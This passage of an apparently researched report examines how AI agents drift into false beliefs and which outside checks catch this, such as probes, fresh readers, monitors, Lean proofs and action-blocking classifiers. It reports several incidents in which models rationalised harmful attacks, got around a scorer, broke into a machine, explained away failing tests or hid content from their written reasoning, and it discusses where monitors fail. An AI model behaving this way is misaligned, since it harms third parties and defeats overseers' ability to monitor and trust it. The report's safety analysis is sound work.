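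Lu and colleagues trained the probes on roughly 8,000 chains of thought from three small models, containing about 200,000 sentences. Claude 4.5 labeled each sentence, and people checked a sample of the labels. Training penalizes a cumulative score that is lower than the score for the latest sentence, which pushes the cumulative score up when there is a strong new sign of error. The cumulative score can fall again if the model recovers.

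The cumulative score at the end of a chain gives a verdict on the final answer:

| Model | Share of final answers that were wrong | Accuracy of the verdict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 76% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 48% | 88% | 92% |

The accuracy on Llama is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every answer "incorrect" would have been right about 73 percent of the time. The result for the DeepSeek model is much stronger, since the same strategy would have been right only about half the time. The DeepSeek model was also the only one of the three trained for reasoning, so the method may suit reasoning models better, but one model isn't enough to tell.

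On Llama, the sentence probe caught only about a third of the false sentences in the first third of a chain, compared with over 80 percent in the last third. This is a serious weakness for detecting drift, because early mistakes have the most time to spread. The alarm threshold may be partly to blame. The probe's AUROC was higher early in the chain, at about 89 percent compared with 82 percent later, so it ranked early sentences well but seldom scored the false ones high enough to raise an alarm. A lower threshold at the start of the chain might catch more of them, but with more false alarms.

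In the examples that Lu and colleagues examined, the cumulative score rose quickly after a mistake and fell only after several correct sentences. They conclude that isolated corrections don't easily remove an error's influence. The fake corrections that Jiang and colleagues observed suggest they may be right. However, the training could have produced some of the effect, because it penalizes a cumulative score that is too low compared with the latest sentence's score, but not one that is too high. Lu and colleagues also removed chains whose labels seemed illogical, such as those with an implausibly sudden recovery.

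Some older probes of a model's internal activity identify false sentences nearly as well as the new sentence probe. SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, had an AUROC of 82 to 91 percent on the same chains, compared with 87 to 93 percent for the new probe. Probes may also learn the peculiarities of their training examples. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar detector on a model's internal state and found that it did worse on questions from a different source. Lu and colleagues used question-answering and reasoning problems, so their results don't show whether the probes would work on an agent that has misjudged where it is.

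A probe also can't detect doubt that a model doesn't have. Probes' success on ordinary mistakes suggests that models often represent false claims differently from true ones, but a model that has fully accepted a false premise may represent it as true. Anthropic's tools detected weak hints of unstated doubt in Mythos 5. They found no sign in the research model's chain of thought that it was hiding uncertainty or privately thought its surroundings were real. If that model had convinced itself that they weren't real, its activations would have matched what it wrote.

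### A reader without the history

The research model's conclusion was in its context, so one way to avoid the error is to have a fresh instance judge the evidence without that context. This can work well. Anthropic's fresh instances called 79 percent of Mythos 5's tool outputs real, while the original run had called about 1 percent real. The method needs only a record of the evidence, kept separate from what the model wrote about it, and doesn't require the correct answer or access to the model's activations.

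A gap between how the original model and a fresh instance read the same output is a warning sign, but part of the gap may be justified, because the fresh instance hasn't read the original model's instructions. The fresh instance might also mistake output from a very good simulation for the real thing, so anyone using this comparison as a detector would first have to measure how often it gives false alarms in environments known to be simulated. Reading outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern that appears only across many.

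A fresh instance will also share any misconception that came from training, so a new copy of Gemini would probably doubt news from 2026 too. Using a different model may help. Anthropic gave nine models the incident transcripts up to a harmful step, presented them as the models' own, and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so almost every time.

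So the full history doesn't mislead every reader, at least when someone asks directly about bias. But Mythos 5.1 identified the systems in Mythos 5's transcript as real only about 65 percent of the time when asked whether they were. That was the best result of the nine, yet there is still a good chance that the second reader will accept the first one's account. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that analyzed the attack on Hugging Face often did too.

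People who use automated monitors must also choose how much the monitors read. Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor flagged the research model's attack only because that model's reasoning identified the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, possibly because it is hard to tell from the actions alone that they harmed anyone.

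Running the monitor both with and without the AI's reasoning, and responding to a flag from either version, would have caught both incidents. It would also produce more false alarms, and it could still miss cases where the actions look ordinary and the reasoning is persuasive. If the monitor flags an action only when it can't see the reasoning, a person can check whether the facts in that reasoning are true.

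### When the reasoning isn't written down

Methods that read the chain of thought depend on models writing their reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this kind of monitoring a unique but imperfect opportunity for AI safety. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

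AISI tested how hard a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to leave content out, this result doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

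The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pre-training, which predict text more accurately, also reason better without written steps. Developers want better pre-training for many other reasons, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible. Still, a model that can solve a problem without writing may write out its steps anyway when it can. OpenAI also describes its measures as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

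If models do write less, RACE will have less reasoning to compare, and its scores will depend more on the answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, which score a chain sentence by sentence, would also have less to work with. Researchers could still train new probes on the activations, but they would have trouble labeling the training data without written steps that a person or another model can judge. Semantic entropy needs only the answers, and a fresh reader needs only the evidence, so both would still work, with the same blind spots as before. A monitor would be more likely to miss a case like the research model's, where the written reasoning revealed the harm.

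Writing out less reasoning might also remove one cause of drift, because a model can't mistake its own sentence for evidence if it never wrote it. But it could still start from a false assumption, which would be harder for anyone else to find. An agent on a long job would also still write notes and summaries, which could pass on a guess even if the reasoning behind it was never visible.

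## Which outside checks correct it?

A note that records a guess as a fact can mislead an agent until something contradicts the note. An outside check is a test whose result the model's reasoning does not determine, such as running a program. It can correct an error only if the result is hard to reinterpret and arrives before the model builds on the error.

Some checks in the 2026 incidents met only part of this description. The scorer in OpenAI's ExploitGym test was independent of the agents but ran too late to correct their theory about it. Mythos 5 saw genuine security certificates early on but mistook them for part of the simulation.

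### Asking the model to look again

The easiest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. This adds no outside information, so it isn't an outside check unless the question itself contains a way to test the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

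Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, school math problems, and questions about cause and correlation. Each model answered, then revised its answer. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on math, and 9 of 26 on cause and correlation.

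The effect depends on the model's starting accuracy a, the share r of wrong answers that it corrects, and the share h of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | −1.1 |
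| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, math | 79.5% | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, math | 92.5% | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | −0.3 |

Both Llama models corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers when revising. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell because it had started with many more right answers. At those rates, revising would have raised its accuracy only if it had started below about 87 percent.

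The last two models in the table are reasoning models, and one of them gained. Phi's result is hard to interpret because about half of its first attempts hit the 1,024-token limit before it finished reasoning. Reasoning models also review their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that these reviews seldom corrected a wrong answer. Over 90 percent confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The 90 percent figure isn't a failure rate, because many of the confirmed answers were correct.

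Self-review works much better when a model can check its answer against the question itself. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which every clause (for example, "A or not B") of a formula must be true. A solution can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check clause by clause. Self-review removed about two thirds of the models' errors and turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1 percent of the puzzles, compared with up to 13 percent of the questions on a general reasoning benchmark.

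In the puzzles, checking a solution against the formula shows whether it is right, regardless of the model's reasoning. A model that doubts the year and has no web access has no similar check. It can reread its reasoning, but nothing in its context establishes the date.

### Search results and test runs

Search and other tools can supply the missing evidence. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval systems, which search an outside source for relevant passages and add them to the model's context before it answers. A program's output is added to the context in the same way. Relevant passages greatly reduced mistakes in Xu and colleagues' tests, but the models in those tests had not yet given an answer when they received the passages.

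A model can have the right evidence and misread it. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) had models check claims that involve numbers. One claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home a record 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure and another gave 3,718 million dollars, which is about the same amount, but the model decided that the sources conflicted. The researchers estimate that this kind of misreading affects about 34 percent of the claims in their main dataset.

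Results improved when a second, smaller model chose among several sampled chains of reasoning. Professional fact-checkers had already judged the claims in the training set, so the second model could learn which chains had led to the right verdict. Making extra attempts only on the more complex claims improved performance by 18.8 percent over a single attempt. The gain came from the fact-checkers' knowledge as well as the extra reasoning.

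Test results are harder to misread than passages of text. If a program should return 408 and returns 418, it has a fault. But a program that passes its tests may still be wrong, because the tests cover only some cases. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs to real software that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

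A model can also dismiss a failing test. In about a tenth of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model explained away a failure. In one, it couldn't work out why a test was failing and decided the failure was an unrelated glitch. Developers can have a separate program reject any code that fails its tests, so the model can't build on faulty code even if it still believes the failure means nothing.

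### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal proof, a computer checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof is an object labeled with the statement it proves. Suppose p is a proof of A, and f is a proof that A implies B. Applying f to p produces a proof of B. Before Lean accepts it, a small program called the kernel checks that p proves exactly the A that f requires. If p proves something slightly different, the kernel rejects the step.

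Proofs in Lean can also use commands that search for the next step automatically. These commands don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the proofs they produce just as it checks proofs written by hand. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasively it is explained.

In November 2026, a 17-million-line proof written in Lean settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude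 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate computer checks that confirmed it and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

A very long chain of reasoning can be sound if something outside the reasoning tests every step. Without any checks, a writer would need to average fewer than one mistake in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of completing 17 million without an error, so the argument that long chains are doomed implies that a correct proof of that length is almost impossible. With Lean checking the proof, Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way, because a faulty step never becomes part of the accepted proof and later steps can't rest on it.

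The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this may prove a different claim about differences from the one they intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems. Some statements were true for trivial reasons, and others were impossible to prove.

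This is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement is only a few lines long and mathematicians can read it. It would be a serious concern for an agent that formalized its own beliefs about its surroundings. Lean could verify that a network with certain settings has no route to the internet, but the agent would still be wrong if the real network had different settings, so somebody has to check the real network.

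### Checking the answers that a model trains on

Outside checks can also protect training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors as they rely less on independent evidence. An extreme case is the collapse of models trained on their own majority answers. Two methods are meant to prevent this collapse with limited checking.

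*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to test a model's answers to math problems. The model attempts each problem eight times. Other software translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward. If the proof fails, they get almost no reward or penalty, and the rewards favor the most common of the remaining answers. For example, if five attempts give the most common answer, two agree on another and one stands alone, the rewards after a failed proof are about 0 for each of the five, 0.11 for each of the two and −0.20 for the last.

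The table gives average scores across nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general ability:

| Model | Trained on majority votes | Trained with the Lean check | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The Lean check did about as well as using the correct answers, but 15.5 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to the steps before the proof, such as the translation into a formal statement, rather than to Lean itself.

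Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed. According to their own formula, this is ordinary majority voting, because the majority answer earns the reward whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet the average score was 4.4 points lower than with ordinary majority voting for Qwen3 and 7.3 points lower for Qwen2.5. They conclude that rewarding unverified answers accelerates collapse, but differences between training runs or in the setup seem a more likely explanation. If runs can differ by that much, the 0.16-point difference between the Lean check and the correct answers means very little. The main evidence for the method is that results were similar in all three models.

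Instead of proofs, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used correct answers for 20 percent of the problems. The benefit depended on which 20 percent. The table shows average scores on six sets of math problems:

| Model | Majority votes only | 20% correct answers, random | 20% correct answers, ideal choice | The paper's method (CARE) | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
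| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Providing correct answers to randomly chosen problems brought almost no improvement, and training still collapsed. Collapse was largely prevented when the answers went to the problems on which a wrong majority would most distort the rewards, but identifying those problems exactly is impractical because it requires knowing all the answers in advance. CARE instead predicts which problems they are from signs such as how the model's attempts disagree.

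CARE beat even the ideal choice of problems, so choosing the right problems can't be the only reason it did well. The other methods used majority votes for the remaining 80 percent of problems, whereas CARE kept only the votes it classified as reliable. Dropping all the votes also helped the other methods. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with correct answers, even random selection did better than it had with the votes included. So a few outside checks can fail if a larger number of unchecked errors keeps pushing the model the other way.

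The checks also have to be frequent. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learned to exploit a faulty checker, and the researchers replaced that checker with a reliable one at regular intervals. Using the reliable checker on every tenth step was enough when the fault had only stalled the model's progress, but they had to use it on every second step when the fault caused collapse.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

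A model's drive to finish a task can lead it to reinterpret a check that it would otherwise accept. Anthropic tries to weaken this drive by taking ordinary training tasks, adding an obstacle that makes them impossible, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

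Anthropic later measured the effect of such training. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained a new version from it with a wider range of alignment tasks. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. In one example of severe bias, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really attacking the registry.

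The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2, but they still went badly wrong in some simulations. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Both did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Training models to stop seems to make them less eager to find an excuse, but they can't learn from it whether a particular website is real.

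### Reminders, exits and blocks during a long task

An operator can also intervene while an agent is working, for example by reminding it of its scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped in Anthropic's replays. With one, it stopped in 90 percent of replays at first, but that share fell to 40 percent within three turns.

If an operator repeated the reminder every four turns, and the agent was equally likely to try something harmful on each of them, the agent would stop about 58 percent of the time, which is the average of the rates Anthropic measured at the four positions. Repeating the reminder before every turn might keep the rate near 90 percent, unless the model learned to ignore it. The operator could use fewer reminders by showing one only when an agent is about to contact a system for the first time, since that is when it matters.

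Permission to give up also worked best early. The research model always accepted an offer to stop without penalty when its target had just disappeared, but it usually didn't once it was debating whether the internet was real. By then it had already started looking for another way to finish.

A model's way of abandoning a task also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 correctly judged that its task had become impossible, but its command to abort failed, and it went on to break into someone else's machine.

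An outside check can block a model's action without changing its reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each proposed action and can block it. Anthropic didn't use the classifier in the security tests, but later applied it to the transcripts. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after an action was blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

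The classifier would have refused only 7 percent of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal security exercise, which its instructions told it to allow. Blocking actions is an independent check on the model's beliefs only if the decision to block doesn't depend on those same beliefs. The original false belief, that the test environment had no internet access, was easy to test from outside. Before the run, a short program could have tried to reach a public website from that environment, and a reply would have shown that the belief was false.

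### Marking what the model observed

Most of these checks add evidence or restrict what a model can do. Another approach is to show the model which parts of its context are evidence. An agent should treat the results of its actions as evidence, but not the fact that it chose those actions, so it has to be able to tell the two apart. Agent software usually marks tool outputs separately from the model's own turns, but this distinction is easily lost when the model writes notes or when compaction turns everything into a single summary.

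Marking text as the model's own could make the model less likely to correct errors in it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models responded to the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. The models often corrected the error only when it came from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across fourteen open models. It was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3 percent, so the models could apparently correct themselves but didn't start doing so unprompted.

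Presenting a model's earlier claims as another agent's work may not correct them, because models don't always doubt what others tell them. In the ExploitGym test, a new agent received its predecessor's guess about the scorer as a fact and became one of the main organizers of the effort to get around the scorer. When Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, it gave too much weight to an adviser who disagreed.

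A more useful label would describe the support for a claim instead of its author. A summary could separate observations, such as "the server returned this certificate", from conclusions, such as "the internet is simulated". The model shouldn't assign these labels alone, since Mythos 5 would probably have recorded the simulation as an observation. The software could store each tool output unchanged, require every claim in the summary to cite one, and mark any claim without a citation as an assumption. A model could still cite an output that doesn't support its claim, but a fresh instance could check the citation without reading the rest of the history.

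When a questioner challenged the research model's evidence for a simulation, the model admitted that it had no sign of anyone intercepting its connection and said it would rewrite that part of its notes to record only the facts it had verified. Nobody has yet shown that such notes would have prevented the drift. Researchers could test this by replaying a long run twice from the same compaction, once with the original summary and once with a summary that separates observations from assumptions.
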